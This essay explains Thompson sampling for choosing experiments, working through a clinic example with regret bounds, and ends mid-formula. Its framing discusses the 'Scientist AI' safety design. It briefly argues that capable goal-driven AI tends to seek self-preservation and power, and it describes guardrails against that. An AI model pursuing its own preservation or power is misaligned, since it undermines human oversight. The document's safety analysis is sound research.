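# Thompson sampling as a way to choose experiments from a pure predictor

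## Predictors, experiments and the problem of choosing

A predictor is a system that only returns probabilities for statements or outcomes. Given a description of an experiment, a good predictor assigns a probability to each possible result. Which experiment to run depends on these probabilities, but also on what the experimenter wants from the result and how much weight to give later experiments relative to the next one.

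Thompson sampling is one of the oldest rules for choosing experiments. It draws one hypothesis at random from current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces it to a 1933 proposal for dividing experimental effort between two treatments in clinical trials. The problem of choosing experiments now also interests some AI researchers who want to build very capable predictors that have no goals and use them to do science. They need something to choose the experiments, and would prefer that it not be an agent.

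### The parts of a choice

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the predictor as a function that takes a query, made up of a context x and a statement y, and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability of y given x. For example, y could be the statement that it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The function is stateless, meaning that its output depends on the current query and not on earlier ones, and its definition does not include actions.

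A lamp that does not light can illustrate the other parts. A *hypothesis* is a complete candidate explanation of how the outcomes of experiments come about. For example, "The bulb is dead and everything else works" is a hypothesis because it determines what will happen if someone changes the bulb or the fuse. A hypothesis may also determine only the probabilities of the outcomes, as a hypothesis about a drug usually does.

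The *posterior* is the set of probabilities of the hypotheses given the data. Suppose that a dead bulb and a blown fuse start out equally probable, and that the radio on the same circuit is silent. If the fuse has blown, the radio is certain to be silent. If the bulb is dead, the radio is silent only because it happens to be off, which has a probability of, say, 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. The products are 0.5 for the fuse and 0.125 for the bulb, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2.

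A *payoff function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, such as 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it does not. Someone has to supply this function. In the set-up of Russo and colleagues, the algorithm learns how outcomes depend on actions, but the function that turns an outcome into a reward is known from the start and represents the chooser's preferences. A *decision rule* uses a posterior and a payoff function to make a choice. One such rule is to make the repair with the highest average payoff, which with these numbers is changing the fuse.

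That rule takes only the next step into account. A *planning objective* is a quantity defined over a whole sequence of future actions and observations, such as the total number of minutes until the lamp lights. Under such an objective, an action can be worth taking for its effect on later ones. Somebody minimizing the total may first plug the radio in elsewhere, which repairs nothing, if the result is likely to save a trip to the shop.

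The last term, *information gain*, is the expected fall in uncertainty about the hypotheses from seeing an experiment's outcome. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy: take each hypothesis's probability p, compute −p log₂ p, and add up the results, which gives a number of bits. Two equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit. With the fuse at 0.8 and the bulb at 0.2 the entropy is 0.72 bits, and since changing the bulb would settle the matter either way, that test has an information gain of 0.72 bits. In general

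information gain = entropy now − average entropy after the outcome,

where the average runs over the outcomes with the probabilities that the predictor gives them. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, show that the same quantity is the average of

log [ P(outcome | hypothesis, experiment) / P(outcome | experiment) ].

Both probabilities in the ratio are predictions, one assuming that a particular hypothesis is true and the other averaged over all the hypotheses. A system that predicts both therefore provides everything the formula needs, which is a large part of the measure's appeal for choosing experiments with a predictor. However, the calculation can require a great deal of computation when there are many hypotheses and outcomes.

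Choosing experiments by information gain still involves a payoff function. According to Rainforth and colleagues, almost any problem of experimental design amounts to maximizing some expected utility of the data, and information gain is the utility statisticians use most often. Anyone who maximizes it has already decided to value information, and specifically information about the chosen hypotheses rather than others.

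Information gain can also be maximized one experiment at a time or over a whole sequence. The traditional adaptive method computes the gain of each available experiment, runs the one with the highest, updates the posterior and repeats. More recent methods plan ahead. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) trains a neural network to choose the next experiment from the history of past ones. The training objective is the cumulative gain over the whole sequence, so early experiments are also valued for the gain they make possible later. *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning* (2022) optimizes a similar objective with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions.

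### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to keep reinforcement learning out of science done by very capable machines. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025) proposed a system called the Scientist AI. It has a world model, which produces a posterior over theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to put probabilities on answers to questions. They want intelligence without agency because almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and gain power, which help with nearly everything else. Training by reward can instil goals that nobody intended, and so can training a system to imitate people, who have goals of their own. They argue that a system that only explains its data would have no preference about what happens next. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from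 LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio now leads this work, contrasts a scientist, who tries to understand the world, with an agent, who tries to change it to get what it wants. The newer design depends on consequence invariance, which means that training never selects a predictor for the effects its outputs have in the world. When the wider system has to act, it does so through a scaffold of ordinary, auditable code, and a guardrail blocks any action whose predicted probability of harm is too high.

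Science needs experiments, and Bengio and colleagues (2025) claim that probabilistic predictions "can be turned into experimental design" without reinforcement learning agents. They describe research as a cycle in which data lead to competing theories, the theories lead to experiments that would tell them apart, people carry out or simulate those experiments, and the results join the data. To choose the experiments, they propose a separate generator network that draws them at random, favouring those with a high information gain. They argue for this in prose, without equations or a proof. Their proposal places the choice of experiment outside the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) makes the same division in an example where a scaffold might propose deploying a software patch and the predictor would forecast the consequences. Whether the whole system remains non-agentic therefore depends on the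 component that makes the proposals. A case small enough to work out by hand makes it easier to see what that component has to do.

### Five experiments and three hypotheses

Suppose a clinic treats a long series of patients in an outbreak of one illness, whose cause is h1, h2 or h3. Their posterior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For each patient, the clinic can choose one of five options. Treatments A, B and C each work well against one cause and badly against the others. Treatment D helps six patients in ten whatever the cause. E is a laboratory test that reveals the cause with certainty but cures nobody. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

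| Experiment | Success under h1 (0.5) | Success under h2 (0.3) | Success under h3 (0.2) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| E | 0 (reveals the cause) | 0 (reveals the cause) | 0 (reveals the cause) | 0 |

The last column averages the success probabilities, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. For A this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. Because a success has a payoff of 1, the average payoff is also the probability a predictor would return for the experiment succeeding.

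Experiments differ in how much information they provide as well as in their expected reward. If the clinic gives treatment A and the patient recovers, the probability of h1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while h2 and h3 fall to 0.06 and 0.04. If the patient does not recover, h1 falls to 0.1 and the other two rise to 0.54 and 0.36. The entropy of the posterior is 1.49 bits before the experiment and 0.95 bits on average afterwards, so A has an information gain of about 0.53 bits. E removes all the uncertainty, so its information gain is the full 1.49 bits.

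Trying D gives no information about which hypothesis is true. Its success probability is 0.6 under every hypothesis, so a recovery multiplies all three probabilities by 0.6 and a failure multiplies them all by 0.4. After rescaling, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again.

### Earning against learning

Suppose the clinic always chooses the treatment with the highest average payoff. That is D, at 0.60, so the first patient receives D. The result does not change the posterior, so the average payoffs stay the same and every later patient receives D too. The clinic never learns which cause is at work, and if that cause is h1, it keeps curing 60 per cent of its patients when treatment A would cure 90 per cent.

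The rule accounts for uncertainty by averaging over all three hypotheses with the right weights, and D is the best choice for a single patient. But the rule leaves out how today's result could improve tomorrow's choice. A clinic that knew the cause would give A under h1, B under h2 and C under h3, so its expected success rate before learning the cause is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.87. Over ten patients, giving D every time yields 6 cures on average, while running E on the first patient and giving the other nine the matching treatment yields 7.83. With three patients, testing first yields fewer expected cures than giving D every time (1.74 against 1.80), but with four or more it yields more.

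Economists have found the same trap in pricing. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) discusses a seller who does not know which of two models describes demand and always sets the price with the highest expected revenue for the current period. Earlier work by Harrison and co-workers had shown that the seller's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. The policy can get stuck at an "uninformative price", which is the equivalent of experiment D. Both models predict the same demand at that price, so no amount of sales data can tell them apart.

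A rule of this kind can go wrong even when its choices are informative. Russo and colleagues describe three actions. The first two have had a thousand trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had five trials with two successes. A rule that takes the action with the highest estimated payoff will choose the first more or less forever. It is right to neglect the second, which is almost certainly worse, but the third might be better than the first, and the rule will probably never collect the evidence. The first action yields data only about itself. In the clinic, D yields no data about anything that matters, so the table is a harsher test than most.

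With the same posterior and predictions, but with information gain as the payoff, the clinic runs E on the first patient and learns the cause. Every experiment after that has zero information gain, so the rule doesn't favor the treatment that works over one that does not. The choice moved from D to E only because somebody supplied a different payoff function. The clinic presumably wants to learn enough and then use what it has learned, and neither payoff function achieves this when applied one step at a time.

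A planning objective deals with this directly. If the clinic maximizes the expected number of cures over all its patients, that total includes the value of information, in the form of the later cures it makes possible. But the best plan can be hard to compute. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* treats the seller's problem as a case of planning when part of the situation is hidden. Finding the best plan for such problems is PSPACE-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them, though particular cases may be easier. A more important difficulty for the Scientist AI is that planning means choosing present actions for their effects on a future one prefers, which comes close to what its designers mean by agency. Bengio and colleagues count a short planning horizon among the ways to make an agent less dangerous. The rule that picks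 D has the shortest possible horizon, but in this example the clinic learns nothing by following it.

Thompson sampling has no horizon either, and it does not always take the action with the highest average payoff. Its actions vary because different draws from the posterior can lead to different actions. The generator proposed for the Scientist AI also chooses by chance, but it draws experiments rather than hypotheses. Can an experiment be chosen by sampling beliefs, without a plan? If so, is that the least agency a choice can have?

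## How Thompson sampling chooses

Thompson sampling needs a posterior and a payoff function. For every choice it goes through the same steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, each with its posterior probability.
2. Assume that the drawn hypothesis is true, and find the action with the highest average payoff under it.
3. Take that action.
4. Observe the outcome.
5. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule, discard the drawn hypothesis and return to the first step.

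The rule that kept the clinic on treatment D, usually called the greedy rule, differs from Thompson sampling only in its first step. It averages over all the hypotheses before choosing the best action, while Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis and chooses the best action under it. Russo and colleagues print the two algorithms side by side, and they are identical except that the greedy one estimates each action's success rate by the posterior mean, while Thompson sampling draws the rate from the posterior.

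Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis, not an outcome, which Russo and colleagues say readers often get wrong. Suppose the clinic draws h1. It then compares the success rates under h1, which are 0.9 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.6 for D, and gives A. If it also simulated whether this particular patient would recover under each treatment, B would sometimes beat A by chance, even after the clinic knew the cause for certain. Kobiela and Gutmann (2026), in *Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design*, explain that the draw represents uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, while the maximization averages over the chance that remains once a hypothesis is fixed.

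Drawing one hypothesis and finding its best action often takes little computation. It takes more when Kobiela and Gutmann use simulators to design experiments in synthetic biology, because an action can be any point in a continuous range and every draw requires a separate search for the best one. They therefore train a neural network beforehand to map each hypothesis to a nearly optimal action.

### Probability matching

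The steps above have a consequence that Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, take as the definition of the method:

P(the rule chooses action a | data) = P(a is the best action | data).

Every hypothesis has a best action, given a fixed way of breaking ties. The rule takes action a exactly when it draws a hypothesis under which a is best. The chance of that is the sum of those hypotheses' posterior probabilities, which is also the probability, given the data, that a is the best action. This is why the method is also called probability matching. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) states both versions of the rule and treats them as equivalent.

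The sum on the right-hand side can be very hard to compute when there are many hypotheses, and it becomes an integral in the continuous case. Thompson sampling doesn't require computing it, because a single draw produces an action with the right probability.

The identity also determines how Thompson sampling divides trials among the actions. The previous section described three actions, two of them well tested and the third barely tried. According to Russo and colleagues, Thompson sampling chooses them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A common alternative is to follow the greedy rule most of the time and occasionally pick an action at random. Those random picks try the second action as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly not the best. Thompson sampling gives the third action nearly all of its exploratory trials. As results come in, the probability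 of choosing that action moves from 0.18 towards 0 or 1 without anyone setting a schedule.

### The five experiments

In the clinic, A is the best action under h1, B under h2 and C under h3. The posterior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so these are also the probabilities with which Thompson sampling gives the first patient A, B and C. The expected payoff weights the average payoff of each treatment by the chance of choosing it:

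0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.41.

Treatment D would have earned 0.60, so the first patient does worse than under the greedy rule. But the clinic learns something about the cause, and the choice probabilities change with the posterior.

| Situation | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Next patient, after A succeeds | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
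| Next patient, after A fails | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The second patient's expected payoff, averaged over everything that can happen with the first patient, is 0.54. The expected payoff keeps rising for later patients towards 0.87, the expected payoff if the clinic knew the cause, because the treatment that matches the true cause also helps distinguish that cause from the other two. For example, B succeeds eight times in ten under h2, twice in ten under h1 and once in ten under h3. As h2 becomes more probable, the clinic gives B more often and the remaining doubt disappears faster.

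Thompson sampling never chooses D or E, no matter how many patients there are. D has the highest average payoff of the five options, but its payoff of 0.6 is not the best under any single hypothesis. D is a good choice only when the cause is unknown, but Thompson sampling draws a cause and then chooses as if that cause were the true one.

The same feature rules out E. The laboratory test is valuable because the clinic is uncertain, but under any single hypothesis there is nothing left to learn. With Thompson sampling, the clinic therefore learns only as a by-product of choosing actions for their reward, which makes the method a poor choice when information is the only aim.

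### Planning with and without a horizon

A planner, by contrast, picks one of two plans for n patients. Testing first yields 0.87(n − 1) on average and giving D every time yields 0.6n, so testing first is better only when there are at least four patients. The planner's first action therefore depends on how many patients are still to come.

The five steps of Thompson sampling don't use the number of patients, so the first of three patients and the first of three thousand receive A, B or C with the same probabilities. In a short series, the rule gives up cures for information that it will hardly have time to use, and it may give even the last patient a treatment with a low average payoff. In a long series, it skips a test that would remove all the uncertainty, even though only one patient would have to go without treatment.

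Besides these two plans, a full planner would consider every other way of making each choice depend on the results so far. This approach, called Bayes-optimal planning, maximizes the expected total payoff over the series, given the prior. Dynamic programming finds the best plan by working backwards. It first finds the best final action for every posterior the clinic might hold by then. For the action before that, it adds each option's expected immediate payoff to the average value of the positions its outcomes could lead to, and picks the option with the highest sum. It repeats this step back to the first patient.

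With two patients, the best plan begins with A. If A succeeds, its average payoff rises to 0.82 and the clinic gives it again; if A fails, the clinic switches to D. This plan earns 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 1.21. Both simple plans earn less, 1.20 for giving D twice and 0.87 for testing first. Thompson sampling earns about 0.95.

The work of finding the best plan grows quickly with the number of patients. Each patient allows eleven combinations of action and result, two for each of the four treatments and three for the test, so there are 11⁹ possible histories, or about 2.4 billion, before the tenth patient. A computer could still find the best plan easily for this small table, because many of those histories lead to the same posterior. Histories rarely overlap this much in realistic problems. Russo and Van Roy call the calculation intractable for the classes of problem that matter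 in practice, and *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* concludes that a Bayesian approach requires heuristic approximations.

Thompson sampling leaves out the step in which the planner values an action for what it may reveal, and relies on random draws to vary its actions enough that it learns anyway. It is therefore not a shortened version of the planner's calculation, although it is sometimes listed among these approximations.

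### From clinical trials to web pages

William R. Thompson worked in the pathology department at Yale. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), he explains that he was interested in "research planning" more than in interpreting any particular data. He argued that, for planning, nobody can object to using even meagre data as a guide when one must act before more can be collected.

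Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restates the proposal for two treatments. Let P be the probability that the first treatment is better, and Q = 1 − P the probability that the second is. Thompson wanted the share of patients on the first treatment to increase with P, whereas a common practice is to treat the two alike up to a certain point and then drop one. He suggested making the share equal to P. The chance that a patient gets the first treatment although it is worse is then P × Q, the same as the chance that a patient gets the second although it is worse, and no other share makes the two chances equal.

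Making the two risks equal does not minimize their total. The expected share of patients given the worse treatment is 2PQ, or 0.42 when P = 0.7, while giving everyone the first treatment would lower it to 0.30. Thompson's argument was about fairness between the two possible mistakes, and it took many decades for anyone to prove that better choices later make up for the extra early mistakes.

Calculating P by hand was laborious, so Thompson built a machine from the lid of a cardboard box and some ball bearings. The box held white balls for the first treatment and dull ones for the second, with one more ball for each treatment than the number of patients who had received it so far. He shook the box and let the balls line up at random. If the first treatment had failed r times and the second r′ times, the next patient got the first treatment when r + 1 white balls came before r′ + 1 dull ones,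 counting from the left. The chance of that is exactly P, so shaking the box selected treatments with the right probabilities without anyone having to calculate them. Computers do it the same way today.

Thompson tried the machine on imaginary patients. In one set of four runs, the first treatment always failed and the second failed half the time, and the machine gave the first treatment to only 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients out of 40. He also extended the machine to more than two treatments, but admitted that the shares it produced were no longer exactly the probabilities of being best. Drawing a whole hypothesis, as in the modern version, makes each action's share equal its probability of being best for any number of actions.

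Researchers largely ignored the method for the rest of the century, although several of them rediscovered it. Interest returned after 2011, when Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, tested it at Yahoo on the choice of advertisements and news articles. The main alternative was the upper confidence bound method, which gives each action an optimistic estimate of its payoff and chooses the action with the highest estimate. In the advertising test, the users' visits and the advertisements were real, but a statistical model generated the clicks. Thompson sampling lost 3.81 per cent in click rate relative to the best possible choices. The best-tuned version of the upper confidence bound method lost 4.14 per cent, the greedy rule 5.00 per cent and random choice 31.95 per cent.

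The gap between Thompson sampling and the greedy rule is small here. Chapelle and Li suggest that the constant change of users and pages already made the greedy rule try different advertisements. Delayed feedback had a larger effect. In their simulation with ten items that came and went, the upper confidence bound method lost 3.8 times as much as Thompson sampling when feedback arrived only once every thousand steps, compared with 2.7 times when feedback was immediate. The upper confidence bound method is deterministic, so it repeats the same choice until new data arrive, while Thompson sampling keeps varying its choices through random draws. Laboratories face the same delay when they run experiments in batches.

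They also tried drawing from a posterior narrower than the correct one, which explores less. This often lost less over moderate periods, including in the advertising test, but in some simulated runs the losses were very large. So drawing from the exact posterior doesn't always give the lowest average loss over a limited time, though it protects against the worst runs.

Chapelle and Li thought a lack of theory might explain why so few people used the method. In 2012 Agrawal and Goyal, among others, proved strong guarantees for the classical problem, in which trying one action gives no information about the others. Russo and Van Roy then extended the analysis to arbitrary priors. By 2017, according to Russo and colleagues, companies including Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix had used the method.

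### Regret and its bound

These proofs concern *regret*, the payoff that a chooser loses by not knowing the best action from the start. Russo and Van Roy define it over T choices as

Regret(T) = sum over t = 1, …, T of [ R(Y(t, A\*)) − R(Y(t, A_t)) ].

Here A\* is the action with the highest average payoff under the true hypothesis, A_t is the action taken at step t, Y(t, a) is the outcome action a would produce at step t, and R is the payoff function. Expected regret is the average of this sum over the randomness in the outcomes, the random draws and the prior.

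In the clinic, a chooser who knew the cause would earn 0.87 per patient, so giving D has an expected regret of 0.27 for every patient. Running E first and then using the result has a regret of 0.87 on the first patient and none afterwards. Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 0.46 on the first patient and 0.33 on the second. From the third patient on, its total exceeds 0.87, so it does worse than testing first. It eventually does much better than always giving D, and the bound shows roughly when.

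Russo and Van Roy relate the regret at each step to what the chooser learns there. They call the quantity that links them the *information ratio*:

Γ_t = (expected regret at step t)² / (information gained at step t about A\*).

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains it roughly as the cost per bit of information about the best action. A small ratio means that the rule loses a lot at a step only when it also expects to learn a lot. The bound is

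expected Regret(T) ≤ √( Γ̄ × H(A\*) × T ),

where Γ̄ is a ceiling that the information ratio never exceeds, H(A\*) is the entropy of the best action under the prior, and T is the number of choices. H(A\*) measures how unsure the chooser is at the outset about what to do, which may be much less than the uncertainty about how the world works.

By the definition of the ratio, the expected regret at a step is the square root of the product of Γ_t and the information gained there, and replacing Γ_t with Γ̄ can only make this larger. The information gained over all the steps cannot exceed H(A\*), the initial uncertainty about the best action. The limit on total regret is highest when each of the T steps gains an equal share of that information, H(A\*)/T. The expected regret at each step is then at most √(Γ̄ × H(A\*)/T), and adding this up over T steps gives the bound.

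Russo and Van Roy prove that, for Thompson sampling, Γ_t is never more than half the number of actions, as long as payoffs differ by at most 1. Only actions that could turn out to be best need counting. In the clinic these are A, B and C, so Γ̄ = 1.5. The theorem uses natural logarithms, so the clinic's 1.49 bits of entropy become 1.03 nats, and the bound is about 1.24 × √T. For 100 patients the bound is 12.4 lost cures, against 27 for D, and for 1,000 patients it is 39, against 270. From 22 patients on, the theorem guarantees that Thompson sampling has lower expected regret than D. The true crossing point may well come earlier, because the actual ratio for the first patient is only 0.73.

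The ratio is infinite for D, which has some regret and no information gain. This type of analysis can't bound the regret of a rule that can lose without learning. Thompson sampling avoids this problem because of the matching identity. Any action it chooses has some chance of being the best, so if knowing which action is best would not change what the clinic expects to see from its choices, those choices have zero expected regret.

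Because the bound grows with the square root of T, the average loss per choice falls towards zero as choices accumulate. Structure in the problem can lower the bound. If payoffs depend linearly on d features of each action, trying one action also gives information about the others, so Γ̄ becomes d/2 however many actions there are. A prior that already favours the right kind of action reduces H(A\*), which also lowers the bound.

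The guarantee depends on assumptions that a real experimenter may not meet. Outcomes must be drawn independently from a distribution that does not change over time, so the guarantee would not hold for an illness that mutated during the outbreak. The main theorem also assumes a finite number of actions.

The prior must also be correct, meaning that the rule starts with the same prior from which worlds are drawn when averaging to get expected regret. If the cause were a hypothesis h4 that was not on the list, the theorem would not apply. Finally, draws must come from the exact posterior, because the proof uses the matching identity, which an approximate posterior does not satisfy.

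Experiments suggest that modest violations are tolerable. Chapelle and Li used a prior that was wrong about the typical success rate, and Thompson sampling still lost less than the competing method. Their advertising system drew from a simplified posterior, and its 95 per cent intervals for click rates contained the true rate 95.1 per cent of the time. This supports the approximation, but the simulated clicks came from the same kind of model that the system was fitting, so the true model was always one it could represent.

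The bound can also be too pessimistic when there are very many hypotheses or actions. Identifying exactly the right one then takes a lot of information, but as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* points out, a rough idea of it is often enough to do nearly as well.

### Drawing a whole environment

In many problems, an action changes the situation in which the next choice is made. A chemist's first reaction determines what is available for the second, whereas treating one patient in the clinic does not affect the next. The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action, and the payoffs along the way. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

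In *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Strens (2000) extended Thompson's idea to such problems. The drawn hypothesis is a complete model of the environment, with a definite value for every transition probability and average payoff. Dynamic programming finds the best policy for that model. This is far easier than Bayes-optimal planning because the calculation treats the drawn model as known, so it does not have to track how beliefs might change.

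Strens's main change was to keep the same model for a whole trial. In one of his test problems, five states form a chain, and reaching the far end takes several moves that give no reward. At the far end, each successful move gives a reward of 10, while the other action gives 2 and returns the agent to the start. An agent that drew a new model after every move might set out for the far end and turn back halfway. Keeping one model makes the exploration consistent, and Strens compares this to how people test an idea by following it through.

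On this problem, Strens's method collected 3,158 points in the first thousand steps, out of about 3,677 possible. A planner that used its best estimates and sometimes tried neglected actions collected 2,855, and a simple learning method without a model collected 1,594. In a maze with 264 states, however, the planner earned twice as much as Strens's method at first, 1,508 against 750, and Strens's method caught up only later. In a large environment, a method that draws whole models can spend many early trials acting on models that are badly wrong.

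Strens offered no bound on regret. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, supplied one for problems that come in repeated episodes of fixed length. At the start of each episode the algorithm draws a model from the posterior, and it follows that model's best policy until the episode ends. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most

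τ × S × √(A × T),

where τ is the length of an episode, S is the number of states, A is now the number of actions, and T is the total number of steps.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the beginning of an episode, the drawn model and the true environment have the same probability distribution given the data. On average, then, the best policy for the drawn model would earn as much reward in that model as the best policy for the true environment would earn in the true environment. The expected regret therefore equals the average difference between what the chosen policy would earn in the drawn model and what it earns in the true environment. Whenever these differ, the drawn model is wrong about some of the states the policy visits, and those visits supply the data to correct it.

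The three also ran simulations against UCRL2, an algorithm that plans for the most favourable environment consistent with the data. In RiverSwim, a problem with six states, swimming with the current leads to a small payoff, and swimming against it, which often fails, leads to a large one. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, total regret was about 69 for posterior sampling and about 1,260 for UCRL2. In randomly generated environments, the difference was only about a factor of six. Osband and Van Roy later proved a tighter bound in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016), and argued that it is hard for an optimistic method to use data efficiently while also requiring little computation.

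The multi-step version does have a horizon, because someone must decide how long to keep each model. Strens bases this interval on how far ahead the system is likely to need to plan. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) notes that when a problem has no natural breaks, the standard algorithm imposes artificial ones. Within an episode, the system pursues a planning objective, which bears on how much agency it has.

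But unlike the Bayes-optimal planner, the rule plans for payoff in an environment that it treats as known. Strens originally called his method Bayesian dynamic programming, and Osband and colleagues changed the name because the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal solution. If the clinic treated every 20 patients as one episode, it would draw a cause once and give all 20 the matching treatment, with an expected 8.2 cures in the first episode compared with 12 from D. It still would not run the test, because the rule plans as if the drawn cause were correct, however long the episode lasts.

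## Reading a choice off a trained predictor

The clinic's calculations so far began with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. A trained predictor usually gives only probabilities for statements or outcomes. What it has learned about possible causes is spread over the weights of a neural network, so we can't simply draw a hypothesis from it. There are still several ways to get a Thompson sample from such a predictor. Each needs a payoff function and a search for the best action, because Thompson sampling requires both. These two parts can be in the question put to the predictor, in ordinary code, or in a second network trained beforehand, and where they are matters to anyone who wants a predictor without goals.

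### Asking which action is best

In the simplest method, the clinic's scaffold gives the predictor the statement "Treatment A has the highest success rate against the cause of this outbreak", and then the same statement about each of the other options. An accurate predictor returns probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C, and 0 for D and E. The scaffold then picks one option at random with these probabilities.

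By the matching identity, this is Thompson sampling, although no step draws a hypothesis.

The payoff function enters through the wording of the question, here through the words "success rate". The wording also determines which decision rule the clinic ends up following:

| Statement about a treatment | Accurate answer | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| It has the highest success rate against the actual cause | A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.2 | Thompson sampling |
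| It has the highest average success rate, given what the clinic knows now | D 1 | Greedy rule |
| It begins the plan with the most expected cures over two patients | A 1 | Bayes-optimal planning |

The question "Which treatment is best?" could mean any of these. To answer the third question, the predictor has to do the planner's calculation or something equivalent, even though it returns only a number between 0 and 1.

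In all three cases, the predictor searches for the best action internally. To return 0.5 for A, the network must have compared the treatments under each cause. This takes little computation with five options, but if the choice is which of ten million molecules to synthesize next, the search is most of the computation, and nobody can easily see how the network does it.

The accuracy of the answers is also hard to check. A patient's record shows whether the patient recovered on A, but not whether B would have worked better. Training data can therefore correct a predictor's errors about recoveries, but its accuracy about the best treatment has to carry over from other kinds of questions. A language model trained only to continue text is even less suited to these questions, because it has learned what people tend to write after them. Its samples reproduce the spread of written opinion, which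 may be far from the posterior. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found it difficult to get language models to explore.

### Single and joint predictions

The clinic could instead ask only about events it can later observe, such as whether the next patient will recover on treatment A. These answers are easier to check, but individually they don't show what the clinic could learn.

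Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. The right prediction for a single toss of either coin is a 0.5 probability of heads. The probability of ten heads in ten tosses is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 2 for the other. After one head, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss stays at 0.5 for the fair coin and rises to 1 for the other. One toss of the second coin therefore gives one bit of information about its future tosses, while tossing the fair coin any number of times gives none.

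A joint prediction is a prediction about several outcomes together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) turns the coin example into a problem of choice. A player has K slot machines and knows that all but the last pay out half the time. The last machine pays out either always or never, with equal probability. The player should try that machine first and stay with it if it pays out. But the prediction for a single play is 0.5 on every machine, so a player who sees only these predictions cannot tell which machine to test. Finding the best strategy then takes a number of plays proportional to K. Thompson sampling uses the joint distribution and tries the last machine on the first play with probability 1/2, however many machines there are.

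Treatments A and D in the clinic differ in the same way. The predicted probability that a single patient recovers is 0.50 on A and 0.60 on D. For two patients on D, the probability that both recover is 0.36, which is just 0.6 × 0.6. For two patients on A, it is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, well above 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The excess shows that the first patient's result gives information about the second's.

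Joint predictions can also matter for a single decision that has several parts. In another example from Wen and colleagues, a service recommends two films to a user who is one of two types. One type is almost certain to like the first film and dislike the second, and the other type has the opposite tastes. The third and fourth films each have a 62 per cent chance of pleasing an unknown user, compared with 50 per cent for each of the first two. If the service predicts each film separately, it recommends the third and fourth, and more than one user in ten likes neither. If it recommended the first two, almost every user would like one of them. A laboratory that has to order a batch of experiments before seeing any results faces a similar choice.

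A predictor that only handles one outcome at a time can still supply joint predictions if it accepts a context, because

P(first and second recover) = P(first recovers) × P(second recovers | first recovered).

The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that the first patient on A recovers and gets 0.5. It then adds that recovery to the context, queries the probability that the second patient recovers, and gets 0.82. The probability that both recover is the product, 0.41. The stateless predictor that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues define would suit this procedure, since the context supplies the earlier outcome and the predictor doesn't need to remember it.

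This is harder for a system that keeps only a running summary of its data. Wen and colleagues prove that such a system must retain nearly all the information in the data about the joint distribution of future outcomes, even if it is tested only on how well it predicts the next outcome. A summary that records only "0.5" for each coin does not show which prediction to change after a head.

To get from joint predictions to a Thompson sample, Wen and colleagues have the system simulate τ rounds of outcomes, with one outcome for every action in each round. The algorithm treats these as if they were real data, draws a set of success rates from the posterior they would produce, and takes the action with the highest rate. If the predictions are perfect, the method approaches exact Thompson sampling as the number of rounds grows. For K actions that each succeed or fail, the expected regret over T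 choices is at most

√(½ × K × T × log K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) × T.
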